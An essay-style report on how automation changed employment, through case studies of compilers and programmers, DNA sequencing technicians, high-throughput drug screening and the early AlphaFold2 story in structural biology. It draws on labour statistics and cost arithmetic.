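The compiler changed the role of these scientists. They did programming that they would otherwise have passed to a programmer, and they could alter a calculation without waiting for somebody else. Some of the programming that compilers encouraged therefore created no programming jobs, and official counts of programmers miss it. Critchlow and colleagues deliberately left out engineers and others who used computers as a tool in their own jobs, so the counts understate how much programming people did.

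### Counting programmers

No one has counted American programmers by a consistent method since the 1950s. Ensmenger and Aspray report the earliest figure in the table below, an estimate from a 1954 conference on training computer staff, and trace the 1967 figure to a study by the American Federation of Information Processing Societies. The 1973 figure comes from *Enumerating full-time programmers*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* based on the 1970 census and government wage surveys.

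The table's figures for recent years come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* (2025) and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* (2026), and from bureau data in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

| Year | Number | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 2,000–4,000 | Jobs available in computing |
| 1967 | At least 100,000 | Programmers |
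| 1970 | 176,500 | Programmers |
| 1973 | 180,000 | Full-time programmers |
| 2024 | 121,200 | Computer programmers |
| 2024 | 1,693,800 | Software developers |
| 2025 | 1,905,400 | Software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers |

The broader count of information technology workers gives some idea of the growth in the number of programmers. It rose from 450,000 in 1970 to 4.6 million in 2014, according to the Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology*. Over roughly the same period, the number of occupational categories grew from three to twelve as new job titles appeared.

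The title "programmer" has become much narrower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now says that software developers design programs, while computer programmers turn those designs into instructions and test them. The duties overlap in some firms, but the modern programmer's job seems similar to the old coder's, with a better programming language. The median programmer earned $98,670 in 2024, compared with $131,450 for the group that includes developers and testers. The bureau expected the number of programmers to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, partly because of further automation, including AI.

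The number of people with the job title "programmer" has fallen by 31% since 1970. But programmers and software developers together numbered about 1.8 million in 2024, ten times the number of programmers in 1970. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because some of today's developers do work that systems analysts did in 1970. If the 1970 figure includes the 102,700 systems analysts, the 2024 total is about six and a half times as large, even without counting any of today's analysts. Growth was large on any reasonable definition, but its exact size is uncertain. Honarvar (2015), in *An Institutional Analysis of the Formation of Jobs in Software Work*, notes that estimates of the whole American IT workforce in 2000 ranged from under two million to over five million.

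### The shortage of the 1960s

In 1967 the press reported that the United States had at least 100,000 programmers and needed 50,000 more immediately. *Fortune* wrote that competition had made programming probably the country's best-paid technical occupation, and that some companies could not find experienced people at any price. Ensmenger says that more than 700,000 people took IBM's programming aptitude test that year, and that a New York firm tried out inmates of Sing Sing prison.

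*Enumerating full-time programmers* later found that the 1973 workforce of 180,000 was considerably smaller than earlier reports had suggested, and advised educational administrators to consider whether so many programming courses were justified as job training. The finding is strong evidence against the wilder forecasts, one of which predicted that the country would need 650,000 programmers by 1970. It is much weaker evidence against the 1967 claim, because filling all the reported vacancies would have brought the total to 150,000, and the bureau counted 176,500 programmers three years later.

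If the figures for 1967, 1970 and 1973 are comparable, the workforce grew by up to three quarters from 1967 to 1970, but by only 2% from 1970 to 1973. Different counting methods may explain some of the drop in growth, but Critchlow and colleagues also report that the 1970 economic slowdown hit the computer field. People who took a course that looked sensible in 1967 could have been out of work a few years later.

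Ensmenger and Aspray argue that the shortage was also narrower than headlines implied, more a lack of experienced, capable programmers than of programmers in general. By 1968 a professional group was complaining about "growing hordes" of poorly trained programmers. The historians also warn that most surviving accounts come from employers and managers, who had an interest in a larger supply of staff. Even so, pay and the number of programmers rose together after compilers had come into wide use, which suggests that demand was strong.

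### Whether compilers created the jobs

Demand for programmers was growing quickly before FORTRAN existed. Speakers at the 1954 conference expected annual demand to double. Between 1956 and 1961 the System Development Corporation alone trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts, largely because it was writing the software for SAGE, an American air-defence system. The government wanted SAGE for military reasons and would have needed programmers for it with or without a compiler. Ensmenger and Aspray see high-level languages (those, like FORTRAN, that hide the details of the machine) partly as a response to worries about the supply of programmers, which would mean that growing demand helped bring about the compiler.

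Much of the later growth was in business, where FORTRAN was less useful. In 1954 only 5% of working computers were in business use. By 1970, manufacturers, service firms and the finance industry employed more than three quarters of all programmers. Backus and Heising admitted in 1964 that FORTRAN was not well suited to large-scale business data processing. Businesses had their own language by then, COBOL, so this counts more against crediting FORTRAN with the growth than against crediting compilers in general.

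Other computer jobs also grew. Total employment in computer occupations more than quadrupled during the 1960s, and most of those workers were keypunch operators, machine operators and repairers, whose work compilers did not do. The simplest explanation is that there were many more computers. Critchlow and colleagues expected further growth mainly because computers were spreading and being put to new uses. They expected easier programming languages to slow the hiring of programmers, because each application would take fewer hours to write.

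The best evidence that compilers had an effect of their own comes from FORTRAN's first year, when users ran it on a computer they already had. By April 1958, more than half of 26 sites with a 704 were using FORTRAN for over half of their problems. Some users took on projects they would not otherwise have attempted. Those writing a program to prove geometry theorems expected it to need about 16,000 machine instructions, and told Backus that writing it in machine code would have been virtually impossible. Cheaper programming clearly created demand for programs. But Backus does not report how many programmers the sites employed before and after, so demand may have grown by less than the factor of four needed to keep them all in work.

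Over a longer period, the effects of compilers and cheaper hardware cannot be fully separated, because each made the other more valuable. For example, a computer centre might spend $1 million a year on programmers and $1 million on its computer, and use half the computer's time for debugging. If computers became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $1.1 million. If a compiler instead cut the cost of programming and debugging by three quarters, the work would cost $875,000. With both changes, it would cost about $310,000. The compiler saves 56% at the old hardware price and 72% at the new one.

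Cheaper hardware doesn't change the labour needed for each program, so it creates programming jobs whenever customers respond to lower prices at all. The compiler reduces that labour, so in this example it raises employment only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.7 at the old hardware price, or above 1.1 once computers are ten times cheaper. Compilers were therefore much more likely to add jobs in the 1960s than when IBM released FORTRAN.

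Compilers did not prevent a boom in the number of programmers, and the 704 users show that compilers made new programs worth writing. But we can't conclude from the growth alone that there were more programmers in 1970 than there would have been without compilers. With hand coding, people would have written fewer programs because many would have been too expensive, but each program would have needed about four times the labour.

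## DNA sequencing and job losses inside a growing field

DNA sequencing means reading the order of chemical units, called bases, along a strand of DNA. Machines took over the work in stages from the late 1980s. New sequencing centres opened with the early machines and hired teams of technicians. Some of those technicians lost their jobs to a faster kind of machine in 2008 and 2009, while genetics as a whole kept growing.

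Employment in a field and employment in one of its tasks can therefore move in opposite directions. Coding had merged into the programmer's job, so a coder could plausibly stay on as a programmer. Sequencing technicians, however, worked in separate production teams, which an employer could cut while hiring other kinds of staff.

### What each machine automated

The biochemist Frederick Sanger devised the standard method of sequencing in the 1970s. It copies a piece of DNA many times, stopping the copies at different points. DNA has four bases, A, C, G and T, so a technician ran four reactions on each sample. Each reaction contained an altered form of one base, which ended any copy that took it up. The A reaction, for example, produced copies ending at every A.

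The technician loaded the four mixtures into neighbouring lanes of a gel and applied a voltage, which moved short copies through the gel faster than long ones. Radioactive labels made the copies show up as bands on film, and somebody read the bands by eye and typed in the letters. If the shortest copy was in the G lane, the next in the A lane and the next in the T lane, the sequence began GAT. Jonathan Eisen, a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1990s, told The Scientist that sequencing 10,000 bases by hand would have taken him at least a year. He stopped sequencing by hand after an early automated sequencer produced them in two weeks.

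That machine used fluorescent dyes, a method researchers at the California Institute of Technology had developed by 1986. Each base had its own colour, so all four mixtures could share one lane, and a detector recorded the colours as the copies passed a laser. The machine eliminated the reading and typing, but people still prepared the DNA, poured the gels and loaded the samples. Capillary sequencers replaced the slab of gel with tubes no wider than a hair, which eliminated most of the pouring and loading.

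Next-generation sequencers read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once on beads or a glass surface. With these machines, laboratories no longer had to grow each fragment in bacteria to get enough of it to sequence.

The costs below come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded the main American centres. Two of its later figures are as quoted in Discover's *Thoughts on the $1,000 genome, circa 2007*, and one is from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The machine speeds come from The Scientist, a 2008 announcement by the J. Craig Venter Institute, and a calculation using Herena's *Application of Manufacturing Tools to the DNA Sequencing Process* (1999).

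| Machine | Work it removed | Output of one machine | Cost of a human genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent, with slab gel | Reading bands and typing letters | 6,400 bases a day at first, about 150,000 by 1998 | About $300 million for the first draft (1999–2000), which also used capillary machines |
| Capillary | Most gel pouring and loading | Up to 2 million bases a day | $50 million in 2003, $14 million in 2006, $8.9 million in July 2007 |
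| Next-generation | Growing and purifying DNA from bacteria | In some cases, as much as 100 older machines | $10,500 in July 2011, under $1,500 in late 2015, about $500 in 2022 |

The 2003 cost is for a carefully finished genome, while the later ones are for drafts. For costs from January 2008 onward, NHGRI also assumes that laboratories compare their results with an existing human genome, so they need to read each base fewer times. But a fall from $8.9 million to $10,500 in four years is far too large for differences in quality to explain.

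### The sequencing factories

The Human Genome Project, an international effort that began in 1990, set out to read the three billion bases of a human genome. At Eisen's speed, reading each base once by hand would have taken 300,000 person-years. Professional technicians would have been faster than a student, but the project also had to read each base several times to catch errors. Its draft averaged seven and a half readings per base, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*.

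The first DNA sequencing machines did not displace a large workforce of manual sequencers, because no funder would have paid for one. Scientists and students had been sequencing by hand in their own laboratories, alongside other tasks. Automation freed them from this work and made large projects affordable, and those projects needed full-time sequencing staff.

The Sanger Institute, near Cambridge in England, opened in 1993 with fewer than 50 staff. At first everyone did everything, but the director, John Sulston, soon began recruiting people with different skills and dividing the work among them. Other centres did the same. In *Request for Center Information*, Wetterstrand (2012) forwarded an NHGRI questionnaire about staffing in 1999 and 2000 that listed separate categories for preparing DNA fragments, production sequencing, finishing, informatics and automation. Finishers closed the gaps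 the machines left and corrected errors, work that NHGRI describes as very labour-intensive.

In 1998, Louis Herena, a student of management and chemical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied one of these centres from the inside, at the Whitehead Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Thirteen technicians, including two team leaders, ran its core sequencing. They picked bacterial colonies off a plate one at a time with a toothpick or similar tool, operated the robots that purified the DNA, poured gels and loaded the sequencers.

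The centre planned to triple its capacity by going from 19 sequencers to 40 and running more samples on each. Herena's model projected that the enlarged operation would need about 17 people. Labour per base would fall by 56%, but output would grow enough that total labour would still rise. The managers wanted to avoid hiring anyone, so they chose to speed up the robots.

Robots did not always save labour. Herena reports that Whitehead's colony-picking robot had technical faults and gave poorer yields than picking by hand, so the centre kept that step manual. Other robots broke down so often that staff had to stay near them. The savings were clearer at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where three technicians on one line prepared fifty plates of DNA in three hours, according to Meldrum's *Automation for Genomics, Part One* (2000). Baylor was aiming for a plate every two minutes with at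 most two people, which would have nearly tripled output per person.

Whitehead's centre later became part of the Broad Institute, a joint venture of MIT and Harvard. By about 2005 the Broad had more than 110 people in its sequencing operation, according to Nicol's *Process Improvement as a Catalyst for Innovation*. Its capacity was 60 billion bases a year, about 40 times the capacity implied by Herena's plan for Whitehead. The 17 people in that plan covered only one stage of the work, so staff had grown at most six- or sevenfold. Labour per base had therefore fallen by at least five sixths in about seven years, without layoffs on the scale of those that followed.

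Celera, the company that raced the public project to sequence the human genome, opened with 300 automated sequencers and 50 people to run them, according to The Scientist's *A Star is Born*. Neither Celera nor the large public centres existed before automated sequencing, so their production jobs were new. The political decision to fund the Human Genome Project, on which the United States spent about $2.7 billion in total, determined the size of the workforce as much as the price of sequencing a base did. But sequencing by hand would have been too expensive for governments to consider such a project.

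### The layoffs of 2008 and 2009

In December 2008 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a non-profit in Rockville, Maryland, eliminated 29 sequencing jobs, two months after closing its large sequencing facility. Craig Venter, the geneticist who ran the institute and had earlier led Celera, said that one new machine could in some cases do the work of 100 older ones, and that the institute therefore needed fewer people.

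The staff he thanked had helped sequence the first genome of an individual person, a project that the institute finished in 2007 after about a year. McGowan (2008), in *#9*, reports that a next-generation machine then sequenced the genome of James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, in two months for about a sixtieth of the cost.

Early in 2009 the Broad Institute laid off 24 genomics staff. A spokesperson told Dolgin (*Broad cuts 24 genomics staff*) that the cuts were "purely related to changes in technology". If the sequencing operation was about the same size as in 2005, it lost roughly a fifth of its staff.

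Both institutes denied that the recession caused the job losses. The evidence mostly supports them, although employers have reason to say this because donors and grant agencies would rather hear about progress than money trouble. The centres that NHGRI tracked had switched to next-generation machines in January 2008, and by October the cost of a genome had fallen from about $3 million to $750,000. The Venter Institute had won more than $13 million in grants and contracts that year. The Broad had received $400 million from its founding donors in September, according to Mathis's *Broad Institute Cuts Staff*. The recession may have affected the timing, but the institutes would have needed fewer technicians even without it.

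The earlier machines had also cut labour sharply, yet employment had grown. One difference was that next-generation machines eliminated more tasks at once. In Herena's model of Whitehead, pouring gels and loading sequencers took 44% of the labour, and capillary machines eliminated most of that. Picking colonies and extracting and purifying their DNA took another 24%. Next-generation machines made those steps unnecessary and also needed far fewer runs to produce the same amount of sequence.

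The other difference was speed. If a new machine replaced 100 old ones and needed as much attention as one of them, output would have to grow a hundredfold to keep every operator employed. The price of a genome fell by 75% between January and October 2008, so hundredfold growth in that time would have required an elasticity of demand of about 3.3. By July 2011 the price had fallen nearly 300-fold, and an elasticity of only 0.8 would have been enough. These numbers are only illustrative, because 100 to 1 was the extreme case and labour per base kept falling after 2008, but they show why demand might catch up too late. The centres needed fewer people as soon as they installed the machines, whereas customers took years to plan and fund projects that used cheaper sequence.

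Demand for sequencing grew enormously. During the main phase of the Human Genome Project, its centres together produced about 1,000 bases a second. The Sanger Institute alone had sequenced 46.6 million billion bases by June 2023, according to its *30 impacts for 30 years* (2023). That averages about 50 million a second over the institute's life. Its staff grew about twentyfold, from under 50 to more than 1,000, and many of the new people did research rather than sequencing.

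Geneticists at Harvard expected more hiring while the Broad was laying people off. Cliff Tabin, who chaired the genetics department at Harvard Medical School, told Mathis that new technology would probably mean recruiting people to run advanced machines. His colleague Robert Kingston pointed out that nobody else associated with Harvard sequenced nearly as much as the Broad. A department that had never had a production team had no such jobs to cut, and cheaper sequencing gave it more work to do. The job losses were concentrated in the centres that had grown most during the previous wave of automation.

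### The work that grew

Cheaper sequencing moved the bottleneck from producing data to interpreting it. To study a patient's genome, a laboratory first has to match millions of short fragments to their positions in a reference genome. It then lists where the patient's genome differs from the reference and works out which differences could cause disease. Experts interviewed by The Scientist said that bioinformatics, the use of computing to store and analyse biological data, grew out of the need to handle the output of automated sequencers. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, later used the same stores of sequence data as an input.

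NHGRI leaves most of this work out of its cost figures, which include the labour, materials and instruments that produce the raw sequence, but not assembling it, identifying variants or interpreting the results. In *Q&A: Yale University's Mark Gerstein on the Real Cost of Sequencing* (2011), Gerstein and his colleagues argue that the true cost of a sequencing project may therefore be much higher than the published figure. The published fall in cost describes the part of the work where people were losing jobs. The cost of analysis, much of which is pay, did not fall nearly as fast.

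The number of jobs in analysis is harder to establish. The US occupational classification groups bioinformatics scientists with other biologists in a residual category, and many people who analyse genomes have titles such as postdoctoral researcher or software engineer. The Sanger Institute's growth is better evidence, because the institute expanded from mainly sequencing into broader research. But the growth of one successful institute with a generous funder does not show what happened across the field.

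Clinical genomics, the use of genome data in medical care, has also expanded. In about 2005 The Scientist described genome sequencing as having only a minor role in the clinic. Analyses of genomes sequenced at the Sanger Institute have since led to diagnoses for thousands of children with rare conditions, according to the Saffron Walden Reporter's *Science at Sanger, from Covid-19 to all of life on Earth*. Each diagnosis needs people to interpret the data, and often a genetic counsellor to explain the result and its risks to the family. These diagnoses show that hospitals found a use for cheap sequencing, but not how many people they hired because of it. Genetic counsellors were already advising families about inherited disease before anyone could afford to sequence a patient's genome.

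The technician's job changed as well. In 1998 the Whitehead Institute's core sequencing staff earned a base rate of about $11 an hour, or $23,000 a year full-time (roughly $46,000 at today's prices). A recent Whitehead advertisement, *Technician, Sequencing & Bioinformatics*, lists skills in Python, databases, Linux and experiment design as well as molecular biology. Another listing, *Technician, Sequencing & Bioinformatics (Genome Technology Core)*, offers $68,000 to $90,000 for a post that combines bench work with computational analysis and advice to clients.

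The comparison involves a single employer, and Herena thought the 1998 pay was low enough to drive away the best technicians. Even so, a large rise in skills and pay fits the pattern Autor and Thompson found in accounting clerks. Sequencers automated the routine part of the job, and fewer people qualify for the remaining work.

### Whether growth helped the people displaced

Most of the growing occupations were hard for a production technician to enter. Pouring gels and picking colonies gave people little practice in programming or statistics, and genetic counsellors in the United States normally need a master's degree. Whitehead had also done little to prepare its staff for other work. Herena recommended training technicians to improve the process, but the centre saw little value in this training and left improvements to a separate development team.

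Some people did move up. Lisa Anderson started as a laboratory assistant at Whitehead in 2000, became a research technician at the Broad, and took a post there developing new sequencing processes in 2007, according to the Broad Institute's *Lisa Anderson* (2026). She had a biology degree when she started and completed a master's at Harvard before her promotion. She had also moved out of production before the layoffs. In *Celebrations, community, and a common aim* (2023), the Sanger Institute interviewed two former finishers from the Human Genome Project who still worked there twenty years after it ended. The institute chose current staff, so the interviews left out everyone who had gone.

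John Burton, who managed a production team at the Sanger Centre, was one of those who left. When Amsen interviewed him for *Life After Sequencing*, fifteen years after the draft genome, he was teaching science in a school. He may have wanted the change, and as a manager he had more options than a technician did.

Nobody appears to have tracked what happened to the 53 people who lost their jobs at the Venter and Broad institutes. Some probably found work in other laboratories, particularly around Boston, where Harvard expected to hire people to run the new machines. Growth in genomics would have helped those who could already program or could afford to go back to university. A new bioinformatics job in the same building would have been little use to the others, but in a headcount of the field it would have offset one of the jobs lost.

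## High-throughput screening and the steps it left unchanged

High-throughput screening uses robots to test large collections of chemical compounds for signs that they could become drugs. A laboratory in the early 1980s could test a few dozen compounds a week, and a large company can now test more than 200,000 a day. Yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending kept falling until about 2010. Screening takes only a small part of the time and money needed to develop a drug, and most compounds that look promising in a screen fail later.

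### From target to trial

A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Biologists build an assay, a test that gives a measurable signal, such as a flash of light, when a compound affects the target. Screeners run the assay on every compound in the company's collection and pick out the hits, the compounds that give a strong signal. Some hits are false alarms, for example when the compound itself glows, so staff repeat the test at several doses and with a different kind of assay.

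Medicinal chemists then make variants of the confirmed hits until they have a lead, a compound potent and selective enough to be worth developing. They improve the lead before colleagues test it in animals and then in people. Clinical trials start with a few volunteers, to check safety, and end with large comparisons against existing treatments. The whole process can take 12 to 15 years and cost more than $1 billion, according to *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011).

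### What companies automated

*Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (Pereira and Williams, 2007) traces the method to Pfizer's laboratory in Groton, Connecticut. Scientists there had been testing fermentation broths for natural drugs. In 1986 they replaced the broths with synthetic compounds and ran the reactions in plastic plates with 96 wells. Each reaction needed a tenth of a millilitre or less, compared with a millilitre in the test tubes laboratories had used before.

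Other companies adopted plates with 384 and then 1,536 wells, and robots to fill and read them. Smaller wells saved time and money. *A review of high-throughput screening approaches for drug discovery* (Armstrong, 1999) pointed out that few companies could afford to test 500,000 compounds a week at $1 a well.

The test-tube and Pfizer figures below come from Pereira and Williams, and the Bayer figures from European Pharmaceutical Review. The daily rates are based on a five-day week.

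| Laboratory | Reported output | Compounds per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical laboratory using test tubes | 20–50 a week | 4–10 |
| Pfizer, 1986 | 800 a week | 160 |
| Pfizer, 1989 | 7,200 a week | 1,440 |
| Bayer, with robots and 1,536-well plates | 1.7 million in eight working days | More than 210,000 |

A laboratory testing 50 compounds a week in test tubes would have needed about 650 years to screen Bayer's 1.7 million. No company would have paid for that, so most large-scale screening was new work, as most large-scale DNA sequencing had been.

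Companies also needed far more compounds to test. In combinatorial chemistry, chemists join sets of building blocks in every possible combination, so ten choices at each of three positions give 1,000 compounds. A 2012 review quoted in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) estimates that the method increased the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Many of the early compounds were impure or contained reactive groups that no drug should have, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Companies later chose the compounds in their collections more carefully.

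Making compounds had historically been the slow step, but faster chemistry left testing as the bottleneck, as one speaker explained at a 1996 conference on laboratory automation (*Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*). Automated screening then removed that bottleneck too, but the animal studies and clinical trials remained.

### A hundredfold gain in a small step

A hypothetical drug programme takes 12.5 years and costs $1 billion, including the cost of failed candidates. Screening accounts for six months and $20 million of this. If screening became 100 times faster and cheaper, it would take less than two days and cost $200,000. The whole programme would still take about 12 years and cost about $980 million, a saving of 4% of the time and 2% of the money.

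Each programme now needs one screener instead of a hundred. To keep all the screeners, the company would have to run a hundred times as many programmes in response to a 2% fall in the cost of each, which implies an elasticity of demand of about 230, higher than that of any product.

Screeners could still keep their jobs if the company tested a hundred times as many compounds in each programme. Companies did move in this direction, and most large firms that use high-throughput screening now have collections of 0.5 to 4 million compounds, according to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. But if a company spends the whole saving on more tests, the programme costs as much as before, and the extra tests are worthwhile only if they lead to better drugs.

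Better candidates would save much more than cheaper tests. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* puts the development stage, which follows discovery and preclinical work, at 50% to 58% of research costs. Suppose the share is 55% and one in ten candidates entering trials succeeds. If the success rate rose to 12%, the company would need to develop 8.3 candidates per approved drug instead of ten, saving about $92 million, more than four times the saving from faster screening.

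Scannell and Bosley note that drugs were more likely to fail in clinical development in the 2010s than in the 1970s. *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry*, a literature survey by Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch (2021), also found that success rates had fallen, while development times and costs per drug had risen.

### The fall in drugs per dollar

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called this Eroom's Law, Moore's Law spelled backwards, because the productivity of drug research had declined about as steadily as computer chips had improved. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises their paper.

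"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) proposed four main causes for the decline. New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of effective old ones. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies tended to add staff and money to research in the hope of beating competitors. The industry also overestimated how much molecular biology and large-scale screening would improve a drug's chances in patients.

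The decline was already more than thirty years old when Pfizer began using 96-well plates, so screening can't have started it. The trend shows that large gains in early research were not enough to reverse the decline, but not how much worse it would have been without them.

In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell gives most weight to the stock of old drugs. Once a patent expires, other firms can sell copies, known as generics, often at about a tenth of the branded drug's price. Generics grew from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%. A company has little reason to look for another blood-pressure drug when good ones cost so little. This resembles the satiated demand that Bessen found for cotton cloth, except that it affects one disease at a time and pushes research towards the diseases that are hardest to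 treat.

### Better tests against more tests

Scannell and Bosley argue that the quality of a test can matter more than its speed. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its ranking of compounds and the ranking from a later, more definitive measure, ultimately approval for use in patients. A perfect test scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. A test that gives the same misleading result every time is reliable but has low validity.

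In their model, each stage of research multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good ones it passes, divided by the share of bad ones it passes. Suppose one compound in 10,000 could become a drug, and a screen passes half of the good compounds and 1% of the bad ones. The screen improves the odds fiftyfold, so about one hit in 200 is good. If a company tests ten times as many compounds, someone has to work through ten times as many hits, and still only about one in 200 is good.

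The company could instead take only the top-scoring compound from the larger collection. If test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, as in the main version of Scannell and Bosley's model, that compound's expected quality is its expected score multiplied by the test's predictive validity. The table gives this expected quality in standard deviations above the average compound.

| Predictive validity | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 | Best of 1 million |
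|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 2.92 |

Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 helps more than testing a hundred times as many compounds. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps more than testing ten times as many, but less than testing a hundred times as many. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that a change of 0.1 could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in throughput when good candidates are rare.

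They suggest that average predictive validity has fallen because good tests fell out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests are poor predictors of whether a drug will work. This would explain how research could become less productive while its tools improved. But it is a historical hypothesis, and companies never directly measure most of the correlations it depends on. The arithmetic is much better established than the claim that validity fell.

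### The recovery since 2010 and the case for screening

The decline stopped around 2010. According to Scannell, annual approvals had stayed between 20 and 30 for decades and have since roughly doubled, but the recovery in productivity is modest compared with the earlier fall. The newer drugs also have fewer eligible patients on average, partly because more of them treat rare diseases. Scannell attributes the recovery to genetics, which helped researchers identify the causes of some diseases and build better tests for them. This explanation fits his theory about validity, although easier approval for rare-disease drugs could have had a similar effect.

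The average cost of bringing a drug to market is still rising. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which covers twenty large companies, puts it at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. The projected return on research was 7.0%, but only 2.9% without the class of drugs that includes the new obesity treatments. These are a consultancy's estimates and depend on sales forecasts, but they suggest that a few very profitable drugs account for much of the financial recovery.

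By 1992, screening supplied the starting compounds for about 40% of Pfizer's discovery projects, according to Pereira and Williams. Of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose starting compound is known, 19, or about a third, came from high-throughput screening, according to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. That share probably understates the method's contribution, because a drug that started with a screen in 1990 might not have reached patients until 2002 or later. Screening clearly works for finding starting compounds, though some of these drugs might have emerged by other routes, and it did little to make trials cheaper.

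### Jobs in drug research

Much of what happened to drug researchers is hard to see in official statistics, because the US occupational classification groups medicinal chemists with other chemists, and total drug-industry employment includes factory and office staff. Research spending is a rough substitute. After inflation, spending per approved drug doubled about every nine years, so it rose about sixfold between 1986 and 2010. Approvals barely changed over most of that period, so total spending must also have risen about sixfold. Even if researchers' real pay rose by half and labour's share of spending fell by a third, the number of people working on drug research would have nearly tripled.

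That figure includes contractors and the staff who run trials, so it does not show whether medicinal chemists also grew in number. It is also weak evidence that screening created jobs. Companies needed more people because each approved drug took more work, not because screening had made research cheaper and increased demand for it.

Individual companies did cut research jobs, often for several reasons at once. In February 2011, Pfizer announced that it would close its research site at Sandwich, in England, where about 2,400 people worked. It had bought a rival, Wyeth, in 2009, and a merged company doesn't need two compound collections or two sets of laboratories. It was also due to lose American patent protection that November for Lipitor, its best-selling drug and main source of income, which gave it another reason to cut research. Pfizer had been using high-throughput screening for 25 years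 by then, so a sudden gain in screening productivity is an unlikely cause of the closure.

Outsourcing is harder to separate from automation. Bill Janzen, who ran early drug discovery at the biotechnology company Epizyme, said in Technology Networks' *Navigating Drug Discovery With High-Throughput Screening* that people overlooked how easily companies could now pay contractors to screen for them. A contractor can spread the cost of expensive robots over many clients, so automation makes outsourcing more attractive. The drug company's headcount falls, but some of the jobs reappear at the contractor.

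In screening groups, robots took over measuring out liquids, moving plates and reading results, and the remaining tasks needed different skills. Biologists had to redesign assays that colleagues had developed for studying a protein, because cost, reliability and speed had mattered little in that work. *Adaptation of High-Throughput Screening in Drug Discovery* also lists preparing reagents and managing the compound collection among the steps of a screen. Robots need engineers to maintain them. The Scientist's *An Overview of High Throughput Screening* describes data analysis and interpretation as among the most challenging parts of the process. These tasks indicate which skills the groups needed, but not how many people they hired.

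In 1995 Pfizer also began adapting its automated screening methods to later tests, which measure how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound and whether the compound is toxic. In 1996 the company could still put only 90 compounds a week through its tests of metabolism, protein binding and stability in blood serum, one-eightieth of the rate its original screens had reached in 1989. Its scientists developed automated chemical analysis to detect each compound and software to read the images from one of the toxicity tests. By 1999 the tests of absorption and metabolism were a regular part of drug discovery at Pfizer.

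## Protein structure prediction and experimental structural biology

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Structural biologists work out these shapes by experiment. In July 2021 the AI company Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, along with about 365,000 predictions that were free to download.

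By early 2024, the number of experiments had not fallen, as it should have if AlphaFold2's predictions could replace them. Structural biologists used the predictions to help solve new structures, which makes AlphaFold2 an unusually well-documented case of a tool complementing experiments. But most of the evidence is counts of structures and papers, and we can learn much less about jobs from these.

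### How crystallographers solve a structure

Most experimental structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers put the protein's gene into cells that will make the protein, then purify the protein and crystallize it. They take the crystals to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and record the pattern of spots that a crystal makes when it scatters the beam. From this pattern, they calculate the positions of the atoms.

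Working backwards from the scattered waves to the protein's structure is hard because the calculation needs both the strength of each wave and its phase (its position in its cycle), but the detector records only the strength. Crystallographers call this the phase problem.

Molecular replacement gets around the problem by using phases from a similar protein whose structure is already known. Software turns and shifts the known structure until the pattern it would produce roughly matches the measured one. It then combines the phases calculated from the known structure with the measured strengths to produce a rough map of the new protein, which the crystallographer corrects until the model fits the data. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins should share at least 30% of their sequence. When no such protein was available, crystallographers had to use slower methods.

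Determining a single protein structure experimentally can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Most attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, tried to make the process as efficient as possible. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that the programme produced finished structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins.

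### What AlphaFold2 seemed to replace

By 2021, structural biologists had solved about 130,000 distinct protein structures over half a century. Cheap DNA sequencing had revealed the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, so fewer than one in a thousand known proteins had an experimental structure.

AlphaFold2 learned from those experimental structures. To predict a new one, it compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Many such clues narrow the possible shapes. The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100.

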